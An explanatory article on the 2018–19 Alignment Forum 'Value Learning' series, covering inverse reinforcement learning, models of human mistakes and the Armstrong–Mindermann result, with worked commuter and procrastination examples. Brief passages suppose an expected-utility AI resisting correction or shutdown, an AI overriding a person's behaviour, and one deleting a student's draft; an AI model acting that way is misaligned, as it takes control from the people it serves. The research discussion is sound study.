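# The 2018 Alignment Forum series on value learning and its central arguments

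## Value learning before the series, and how the series was put together

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that tries to get AI systems to infer what humans want from evidence such as their behavior, so that nobody has to write it down by hand. "Value Learning" is also a series of essays published between late October 2018 and early February 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled the series and wrote most of it. The rest reprints older work by Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. A common plan for safe superintelligent AI at the time was to have the machine learn human values in full and maximize them. Shah used the series to argue that this plan is probably the wrong one.

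### Utility, reward and a commuter

A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Since an action's outcome is rarely certain, decision theorists multiply each possible outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest sum is an expected utility maximizer.

A commuter has two routes to work. The bridge takes 20 minutes on three mornings out of four and 60 minutes on the fourth, when traffic jams. The river road always takes 35. If her utility is minus the minutes she spends traveling, the bridge has an expected utility of −(0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60) = −30 and the river road −35, so she should take the bridge. But if the 60-minute trip also makes her late, and she minds that as much as another 40 minutes of travel, the bridge falls to −40 and she should take the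 river road.

A reward function does a similar job but scores each step, for example −1 for every minute on the road and −40 for arriving late. In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and the system tries out actions until it finds a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to work out the unknown reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes it as the attempt to infer human rewards or preferences from observed behavior.

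Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in one of the essays that Shah reprinted, set out the standard version. The algorithm starts with a set of states (where the commuter is, and when), a set of actions (the turns she can take) and a transition function, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. It also starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R. It then multiplies that prior by the probability that someone pursuing R would have taken each action a in the state s where she took it:

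P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the commuter has two candidate rewards, one in which only minutes count and one in which lateness counts too, and the algorithm starts by treating them as equally likely. It models her as picking the better route under her true reward on nine mornings in ten. Over five mornings she takes the river road four times and the bridge once. If only minutes count, the bridge is better, and the probability of those choices is 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00009. If lateness counts too, the river road is better, and the probability is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.06561, which is 729 times as large. The algorithm therefore assigns a probability of about 99.9% to the reward in which lateness counts.

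The inference is certain only because it rests on the nine-in-ten figure and the assumption that the commuter knows how the bridge behaves, and nobody observed either. A commuter who wrongly believes the bridge is closed would leave much the same record.

### Why the function had to be right

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, recalls that when he entered the field he thought the whole problem was getting an AI to have the "right" utility function. The writing he had encountered took for granted that a superintelligent AI would maximize some utility function over the long term, and seldom presented this as an assumption, which made it hard to question. This view was supported by a family of coherence arguments, according to which an agent with preferences can be exploited if it does not follow probability theory and expected utility theory. A superintelligent agent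 would surely not leave itself open to exploitation, the reasoning went, so it must be an expected utility maximizer. If its utility function were slightly wrong, it would pursue the wrong thing very capably. It would also have reason to resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off or edits the goal, so the function would have to be right the first time. When a Cambridge reading group took up the series in February 2019, Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, called learning or writing down all of human values the "traditional" research agenda, and almost the only solution for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals.

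Few people thought they could write the function down. The usual warning is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. *Reward Learning*, a Stanford lecture by Van Roy (2025), still opens with his story. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way around the difficulty, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The designer describes a procedure for finding the values, and the AI carries it out. Ambitious value learning also leaves the AI to find the values, and has it infer them from human behavior.

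### Ambitious value learning

Shah's opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, begins with the specification problem, which is to define the behavior we would want from an AI system. Getting a system to produce that behavior is a separate and larger problem. A definition may therefore require infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human, as long as it determines in theory what the system would do. Shah counts HCH as one attempt at such a definition. HCH is Christiano's thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who have the same kind of help.

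Shah then assumes "by fiat" that the AI maximizes the expected value of an explicitly represented utility function, which may depend on the whole history of the world as well as its present state. He notes that people usually defend this model with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, or with AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. He leaves the defense for later. Within the model, specifying good behavior means specifying a good utility function. Even small errors in a handwritten function can lead to bad results, but machine learning is good at using data to pick the right hypothesis out of a vast number. Ambitious value learning is the proposal to learn the function from human behavior, well enough that a far more capable AI can maximize it.

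The assumption of unlimited data goes well beyond questions and ordinary observation. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, asked in the comments whether it covered only those. Shah replied that it covered much more, and added a sentence to the essay saying that an experimenter may put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with fake memories of a life so far, and see what the person does. With that much data and computing power, several practical problems no longer arise. The AI will not act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has settled. New situations will not make the function invalid, since the experimenter can test those situations too. Neither the learning nor the later optimization will get stuck on a solution that is better only than similar ones.

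Shah cautions that ambitious value learning could solve the specification problem and still be unsafe in practice, because all those problems return once data and computing power are limited. We would learn more from failure, because if the function cannot be found even with a complete record of what a person would do in every conceivable situation, collecting more real-world data will not help.

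Dai doubted that the assumption was enough. He objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so running them through many invented lives cannot yield one complete and consistent utility function. Shah said the series would not address this, but suggested starting from the person as they are now, real memories included, and adding experiences from there. He added that anyone who finds the objection convincing has a good reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI optimizes an expected utility, with or without value learning. That seems right, and it makes the objection more serious than its place in a comment thread suggests.

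Others doubt that people have a true utility function at all, given how often their choices contradict each other. Shah replied that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best one, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. A commenter found this no clearer than the original, because "best" assumes a standard that nobody knows how to state. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. His construction shows that a suitable function exists if a best course of action does, but it doesn't show how anyone would recognize that course of action.

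### Why copying people is not enough

Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match an expert, for instance by inferring a reward from the expert's driving so that a machine can drive about as well. Ambitious value learning has to do better, since its purpose is an AI that improves the world beyond what people could manage by themselves. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, the essay that closes the first chapter, Shah argues that exceeding human performance also matters for safety, because if safe methods stop there, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that go further.

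Greater accuracy does not help here. Paul Christiano, whose essay Shah placed second in the chapter, writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther." If the commuter takes a wrong turn every Monday, a system that treats all her behavior as a perfect expression of what she wants will conclude that she likes the detour and drive her along it. To get her to work sooner, the system needs a mistake model, an account of where her behavior departs from what would serve her values. The November essays discuss whether the system can learn such a model from the same behavior, and Armstrong proves there that it cannot without further assumptions.

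### How the series appeared

The Alignment Forum launched officially on 29 October 2018 after a beta that began in July, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum of about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Only some 50 to 100 researchers could post there directly, but everything also went up on the discussion site LessWrong, where anyone could comment. The LessWrong team, which built the forum, had arranged three series to introduce newcomers to the field, with about one post a day among them. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, was about agents that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI (2018) announced it together with the forum on launch day. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* described a way to train AI systems by letting people break hard tasks into easier ones with the help of earlier systems. The third series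 was Shah's, on value learning.

Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in his fourth year, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. He was best known for a weekly newsletter summarizing alignment research, and the first part of the series is similar. In the preface he said he wanted to gather the best public writing on ambitious value learning and connect it with a single narrative. Early users of the forum had shown some interest in such work, with 34 of them rating explanations of existing research 3.7 out of 5, against 4.4 for new theory.

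In the preface, Shah was confident that the obvious formulation of ambitious value learning had major and potentially insurmountable conceptual hurdles, given how AI systems then worked. He allowed that a different formulation, or assumptions built into the system by hand, might overcome them, and he urged readers to try to disprove each argument. In the comments on his first essay, he said more bluntly that he would argue ambitious value learning was "probably not what we should be aiming for."

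Shah had not finished the second half of the series when he published the preface. He promised two parts there, but the contents page of *Value Learning* lists three chapters. The first, "Ambitious Value Learning", sets out the plan and its difficulties. In the second, "Goals vs Utility Functions", Shah asks why anyone thought an AI needed a utility function. The third covers narrow value learning, which aims only at the limited goals people have in some domain. Five of the essays are reposts, and Shah wrote the rest. One of the reposts, Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, first went up on 13 October 2017, about a year before the series began, according to the LessWrong page *Humans have no values*. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* is the most technical, and Shah told readers without a machine learning background that they could skip it.

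| Chapter | Essay | Author | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Preface | Shah | late October 2018 |
| 1 | *What is ambitious value learning?* | Shah | 1 November 2018 |
| 1 | *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Christiano (repost) | 3 November 2018 |
| 1 | *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* | Armstrong (repost) | 5 November 2018 |
| 1 | *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* | Steinhardt (repost) | 7 November 2018 |
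| 1 | *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Steinhardt and Evans (repost) | 9 November 2018 |
| 1 | *Future directions for ambitious value learning* | Shah | 11 November 2018 |
| 2 | *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* | Shah | December 2018 |
| 2 | *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* | Shah | December 2018 |
| 2 | *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* | Shah | January 2019 |
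| 2 | *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* | Shah | 7 January 2019 |
| 3 | *What is narrow value learning?* | Shah | 10 January 2019 |
| 3 | *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* | Christiano (repost) | January 2019 |
| 3 | *Human-AI Interaction* | Shah | 15 January 2019 |
| 3 | *Reward uncertainty* | Shah | January 2019 |
| 3 | *Following human norms* | Shah | 20 January 2019 |
| 3 | *The human side of interaction* | Shah | 24 January 2019 |
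| 3 | *Future directions for narrow value learning* | Shah | 26 January 2019 |
| 3 | Conclusion | Shah | 3 February 2019 |

A commenter on the forum post *IRL in general environments* quoted a sequence's author, evidently Shah, as having written it partly to tell everyone that researchers were not even investigating a plan to run inverse reinforcement learning on humanity and maximize the result. The commenter replied that Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley center where Shah worked, still gave the opposite impression in articles and interviews. One article the commenter cited was from November 2018, the month the first chapter came out.

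## November 2018: why learning values requires a model of human mistakes

Paul Christiano raised the first objection in the series. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, written earlier for his AI control blog, discusses a plan to observe what people say and do, infer what they want, and try to improve the world by that standard. Christiano liked much about the plan, including that researchers could start building such systems at once and could check in each domain whether AI's ability to serve inferred goals was keeping up with its ability to act. But he doubted its assumption that a person is an imperfect rational agent whose real values an observer can extract.

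### Perfect prediction is not enough

To isolate that assumption, Christiano removes the practical obstacles, as Shah does. The AI has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this "easy goal inference problem" was far from solved, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

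The AI can already imitate the person perfectly by using the table. To do better than the person, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which entries to overrule. Everything the AI does differently from the person therefore comes from that model, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

The usual machine learning method, picking the model that predicts the data best, cannot supply this model of human mistakes. Two mistake models that both reproduce the table predict equally well, even if one treats a habit as an error and the other treats it as a pleasure the person values. More data would not help to choose between them, because the table already contains all possible data.

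The mistake models in use at the time were very simple. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias toward better actions. Christiano objected that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with noise added. A principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would probably be "reproductive success", which few people want an AI to maximize for them. He thought cognitive science might one day answer the question, but was more likely to show that the question was never well defined.

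### Four accounts of one commuter

In his essay, Armstrong explains why an AI can't learn a person's biases and values together from the same behavior without further assumptions. The essay is based on a paper that he and Sören Mindermann presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π. The AI has perfect information about π and the environment, and has to find the right pair.

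On three mornings, the commuter from the earlier example hears about the traffic on the radio before choosing her route. The river road always takes 35 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed. She takes the bridge on a clear Wednesday, the river road on a jammed Wednesday, and the river road again on a clear Monday, even though the bridge would be faster. Each account below correctly predicts all three choices.

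| Account of her | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving that reward would drive | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature of habit | To save minutes | Faster road, except on Mondays | Bridge, river, bridge | 75 |
| Rational | To save minutes, though the river road on a Monday is worth 20 minutes to her | Road with the highest score | Bridge, river, river | 90 |
| Anti-rational | To spend minutes, though the river road on a Monday costs her 20 | Road with the lowest score | River, bridge, bridge | 115 |
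| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the table, whatever the reward | Anything | 75 to 130 |

On the rational account, the river road scores −35 + 20 = −15 on a clear Monday and the bridge scores −20, so she picks the river road. Reversing every sign makes the scores 15 and 20, and the anti-rational commuter picks the lower one, which is again the river road. Most people would say the first account is right, or perhaps the second if she is fond of the river. An AI that adopts the third will predict her behavior perfectly but drive her into a traffic jam for an hour.

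Anyone can be modeled as perfectly rational in the same way, by using a reward function that gives 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Narrowing the field to the compatible planner-reward pairs therefore teaches us nothing about the reward, since it rules out no reward function. A reader of *Humans have no values*, the earlier version of the essay, had suggested that this narrowing must at least teach us something about what the agent values.

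Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling all the scores is harmless because it changes no choices. Observing a rational person in one environment leaves gaps in what we know about their reward function, but observing them in enough other environments can fill those gaps. When nobody knows how rational the person is, further observation does not help, and the possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this damage by regret, the gap between the most any policy could have earned under the true reward function and what the AI's policy earns. They use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the AI cannot rule out that reward function.

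Armstrong also gives an example in which knowing an agent's entire algorithm does not settle what it wants. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch might be coercion that overrides its love of the first button, a release that lets it pursue its love of the second, or a change in which of the two it enjoys. People have such switches too, since brain surgery or propaganda can change what even a very rational person does. An AI may also have a motive to use them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI serving an imperfectly rational person's reward can gain by overriding the person's behavior, if only to make the person better at maximizing that reward.

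### Why the simplest account need not be the sensible one

Scientists routinely face many explanations that fit the data equally well, and Occam's razor is the principle that they should prefer the simplest. Armstrong at first thought this principle might work here too. Its standard formal version measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

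The argument against it starts with the simplest planner and reward compatible with the commuter's behavior. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward and yields her policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into the indifferent planner, which is paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The indifferent account is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest account. The same holds for the rational account that scores whatever she does as 1, and for its anti-rational mirror image. Adding two minus signs to any sensible account also gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite but pursues it so badly that her behavior is the same.

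"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account and every alternative takes up pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which each of these operations adds at most a small constant to the length. They admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. Occam's razor still fails if it counts the program's running time as well as its length, because the indifferent account takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Shah warned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He took it as only suggestive evidence that the techniques machine learning engineers use to favor simple models would fail too.

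Even with a reasonable language, the proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the absurd accounts are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible account is far from it. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program, so an account ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable. Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's behavior simulates someone who wants to save minutes and has a Monday habit. The program for the indifferent account would then contain all of that, plus an instruction to discard the reward. It would be slightly longer, so Occam's razor would favor the sensible account.

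To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any sensible account is well above the minimum. They call this a conjecture and defend it mostly with qualitative arguments, since a formal definition of "sensible" would already come close to solving the problem. One argument is that a sensible account contains a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone would have to quantify every such bias. But a person's policy is also enormously complicated, and only information beyond the policy counts here.

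Their argument from disagreement is better, because it is about that extra information. They cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people can agree on what someone does and still disagree about which parts are mistakes, then the behavior alone doesn't determine the answer. But this doesn't show how much information is missing, and the conjecture holds only if a lot is.

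They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one. This is weak evidence that no such way exists, because none of them had a complete table of anyone's behavior.

If the conjecture is false, the razor may well reject the indifferent account, but it still doesn't reliably favor a sensible account over its negative. Which of those two is a few bits shorter depends on the language used to describe them, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI should pursue human values or their opposite.

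### What a few assumptions would change

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare this with David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. They still saw some hope. People regularly judge one another's aims and lapses and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. The question of whether AI systems can learn these assumptions from human writing became relevant when large language models arrived.

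One possible assumption is that some ways of reaching a decision reveal its purpose. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his manner that he has the four tens, and be letting him win to flatter him. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her decision relied on an estimate of the cards or an estimate of Bob, but would need to know which process in her brain was which, and that is hard to determine. Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we also use normative assumptions to interpret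 those hands.

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, a reader argued that a few obvious constraints on the reward function would be enough. The reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which they thought justified discarding any reward function that favored the stabbing. Armstrong replied that rejecting particular reward functions is easy, but each rejection supplies at most one bit of information, and many of the remaining functions are simpler than the sensible one. He added that anyone who supplies enough constraints to single out the sensible function has in effect written it by hand. The reader answered that one test discards many harmful reward functions at once and asked why that wasn't good enough, but the two did not settle the question.

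The commuter example suggests that each was partly right. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational account. It also rules out the indifferent one, since someone with no preferences can't do better than chance at satisfying them. But it doesn't rule out the account on which she loves the river on Mondays, and an AI that believes this will drive exactly as she does. A crude assumption can therefore protect people from having their values reversed, but to outperform them, the AI needs much more specific information about which of their habits are mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that even the crude assumption carries a risk. If human actions are in fact making a dystopia more likely than random actions would, an AI that assumes we are good at getting what we want will infer that we want the dystopia.

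With the whole table available, modeling mistakes and learning values are nearly the same problem. If the AI is told that the Monday detour is a mere habit, it can work out that the commuter wants to save minutes, and if it is told that she only wants to save minutes, it can work out the habit. Christiano made a stronger claim, which nobody has proved, that a model of human imperfections is probably no easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. Joar Skalse, who studied these questions for a doctorate at Oxford, goes further in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, writing that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would amount to knowing how to build artificial general intelligence.

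But an AI that drives someone to work needs much less than a complete account of human mistakes. Christiano made an exception for such narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is about right. He did not expect the exception to extend to designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong later explained the difference between prediction and value learning using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he describes a separate stance that we take to identify a person's preferences so that we can satisfy them. Predicting the person's behavior better does not show that we have identified those preferences correctly.

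### What remains open when the person is rational

Even if the AI has the right planner, behavior doesn't fully determine the reward. With three mornings and two roads, the AI has to find six scores, but the commuter's behavior provides only three numbers, her probability of taking the bridge on each morning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the general case, in which an economist has to add one restriction for every situation to reduce the number of unknown scores to the number of choice probabilities.

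*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is itself a reward that fits the behavior perfectly. If the commuter takes the river road four times in five, the river road scores −0.22 and the bridge −1.61. This is a noisy version of the explanation that she simply wants to do whatever she does. The scores don't take travel time into account, so we can't use them to tell what she would want if the bridge became faster.

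How much this matters depends on where the AI will use the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards cannot be told apart using each of several kinds of data. Their main case for inverse reinforcement learning is a Boltzmann-rational person, who takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA). A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β is higher the more reliably the person chooses well. Two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behavior exactly when two kinds of change can transform one into the other.

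The first is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the person leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, Φ gives each state its bonus, and γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with a version of this result in 2002. The other change moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average.

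Neither does any harm if the AI acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, every reward that fits the behavior ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true reward does. The person's errors help because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. Someone who takes the better of two roads four times in five, with a β of 0.1 per minute, reveals that it is better by about 14 minutes, whereas someone who always takes it reveals only which road is better.

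A false reward that correctly predicts the commuter's choices can still lead to bad advice when the environment changes. Without her radio, the bridge is again a gamble. It jams one morning in four and scores −30 on average, against −35 for the river road. A reward of −40 for a clear crossing and 0 for a jam has the same average and predicts the same choices, although it describes someone who prefers jams. If engineers then improve the bridge so that it jams only one morning in twenty, its true average rises to −22. Under the false reward, its average drops to −38, so the AI sends her along the river road.

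Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in how actions lead to outcomes removes the guarantee, and so does almost any change in the discount rate. Suppose the AI infers a false reward of −180 for a clear crossing and +420 for a jam, which fits all the commuter's earlier choices. If jams then become one percentage point rarer, the AI will choose the wrong road. These are worst cases, and they depend on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. A commuter who loves jams that much is implausible, but ruling her out requires a judgment about which rewards are likely, and the AI would need to get that judgment from somewhere other than her behavior.

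Experiments can help with this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a researcher may be able to identify the reward by observing how people's behavior changes across environments. Observing the commuter's choices after the repairs would rule out the reward of −40 and 0. Shah assumes unlimited data, which allows any number of such experiments. This ambiguity therefore largely disappears in the series' idealized setting, but the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found remains.

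The remaining difficulty is that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want, and assumes only that their average regret shrinks toward zero over time. In general, such a person's behavior reveals only the preferred action in each situation. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward has a bound that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational commuter would have to know the exact value of both roads every morning and choose between them partly at random.

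## November 2018: what a slightly wrong model of people does to the values inferred

If an AI can't learn a person's mistakes from behavior alone, its designers could write a model of those mistakes by hand and improve it each time it fails. The model would be incomplete, but it should do better than assuming people are perfectly rational. Shah raised this plan when he reprinted Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, because the essay explains why a wrong model is worse than it looks. Steinhardt wrote it in January 2017 and followed it a month later with an essay he wrote with Owain Evans on inverse reinforcement learning.

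### Why good predictions can hide wrong values

A statistical model allows a range of possibilities, and fitting it means choosing the one that best matches the data. Steinhardt calls a model misspecified if none of those possibilities is the true one. He illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the true curve is y = x², the best line for data between 0 and 2 rises by 2 for each unit of x and fits tolerably there, but at x = 10 it predicts about 19, when the true value is 100. A million more points between 0 and 2 would give the same line, so the problem is different from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data.

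A wrong model causes more trouble when the quantity of interest is hidden. Economists infer people's utility functions from what they buy, and Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. People want cold drinks on hot days. If they also pay by phone more often in summer, the model may attribute a taste for cold drinks to phone users. It may also shrink the differences between everyone's utilities, so that random noise can account for the choices it can't otherwise explain. The model can still predict sales well, but Steinhardt points out that the variable labeled "the utility function" need not be people's actual utility function.

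A commenter objected that an AI able to learn values would be doing science, and would drop the straight line as soon as a curve fitted better. This works for the first example, where the misfit eventually shows in the data, but less well for the second kind of case, because two models can predict the same purchases while attributing different wants to the buyers.

Steinhardt proposed requiring a model to predict choices well in many counterfactual situations, including ones that never occur. The model would then have to get right every part of the utility function that could affect a choice. He admitted that it was unclear how to train a system on situations nobody observes. The second essay contains a worse problem for this remedy. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in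 denial about his health or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his choices accurately across a wide range of imagined situations, but few people would want an AI to offer him cigarettes because of it. Steinhardt and Evans thought his choices after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period might be a better guide to what he values, though nobody had turned that idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

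### Options, information and long-term plans

An AI can misread even someone who makes no mistakes. If the commuter's van is too tall for the bridge and the AI doesn't know this, her choice of the river road looks like a strong dislike of bridges. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed seems to have wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password seems to enjoy resetting it. Identifying the action also takes assumptions. When a pilot on video hits back at an attacker, an algorithm has to decide whether a reflex is evidence of his values, and the video doesn't show what he was thinking.

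Long-term plans cause a subtler error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which he enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of his days correctly. A model that includes the goal could score 100%, but if it gets two days wrong for an unrelated reason, it scores 98%. Choosing the more accurate model then means choosing the first, which will wrongly predict that he carries on with the boring task when a shortcut to the goal opens up.

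Steinhardt and Evans called it reasonable to expect the true model to predict the details of behavior better, since a person working toward a goal does the boring task in a recognizably different way. But they pointed to language modeling, where programs that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted it better than programs built on grammatical trees, even though linguists thought the trees described language correctly.

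Plans are still harder to infer from the available data, because internet companies mostly have short snapshots of many people. For example, if a candidate gains two points in the polls, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Polls that sample different people each time can't show which happened. Shah noted that this particular worry disappears if the AI has a person's entire policy.

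### How Boltzmann rationality misreads a procrastinator

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning allows for human error by assuming the Boltzmann rationality described earlier. Written out in full, the probability of an action is:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and choosing perfectly afterwards. As before, a higher β means more reliable choices. With β = 2 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 88% of the time.

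This model treats mistakes as random and serious ones as rare, but a procrastinator keeps making the same kind of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper, and writes it on the last day. Suppose the tedium is worth −1 to her and the finished paper will be worth 3 later, but she counts anything that isn't happening today at half its value. This is a crude form of hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the near future. Writing today is worth −1 + 3/2 = 0.5 to her, and writing tomorrow seems worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so she waits. She reasons the same way every morning until day nine, when she writes the paper because putting it off again would get her nothing.

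Now let an AI with β = 2 consider two possibilities, that the paper is worth 3 to her or only 0.5. (Finishing early is very slightly better, by too little to affect the figures.)

| | Paper worth 3 | Paper worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of writing | 2 | −0.5 |
| Value of waiting, days 1 to 8 | 2, since she can write later | 0 |
| Probability that she waits, each day | 50% | 73% |
| Probability that she writes on day 9 | 98% | 27% |
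| Probability of all nine choices | 0.0038 | 0.0219 |

The record is almost six times as probable if she doesn't care about the paper. An AI that began with even odds is now 85% confident that she doesn't care. Its average estimate of the paper's value is 0.87, which is too low to justify writing it, so the AI would advise her to give up. If she does the same with ten papers, the odds against her caring reach about 37 million to one.

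Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the algorithm also estimated how noisy Alice was. After Alice had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she valued the task less than the effort. When she finished on the last day, it attributed all her behavior to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. A second algorithm, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

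An observer who knows a person's bias can even learn more about that person's rewards than about a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where it is.

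### An attempt to learn the biases

Correcting for the wrong bias is also dangerous. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting instead may decide that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

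They therefore tried to have a neural network learn how people plan. In place of people, they used programs that moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One program planned perfectly and five had biases. Two of the five were hyperbolic discounters: a naive one that gave in to nearby temptations and a sophisticated one that took detours to avoid them. Another overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, another underestimated it, and the last planned only a few steps ahead. Each of the six also had a version that chose its moves with Boltzmann noise, making twelve programs.

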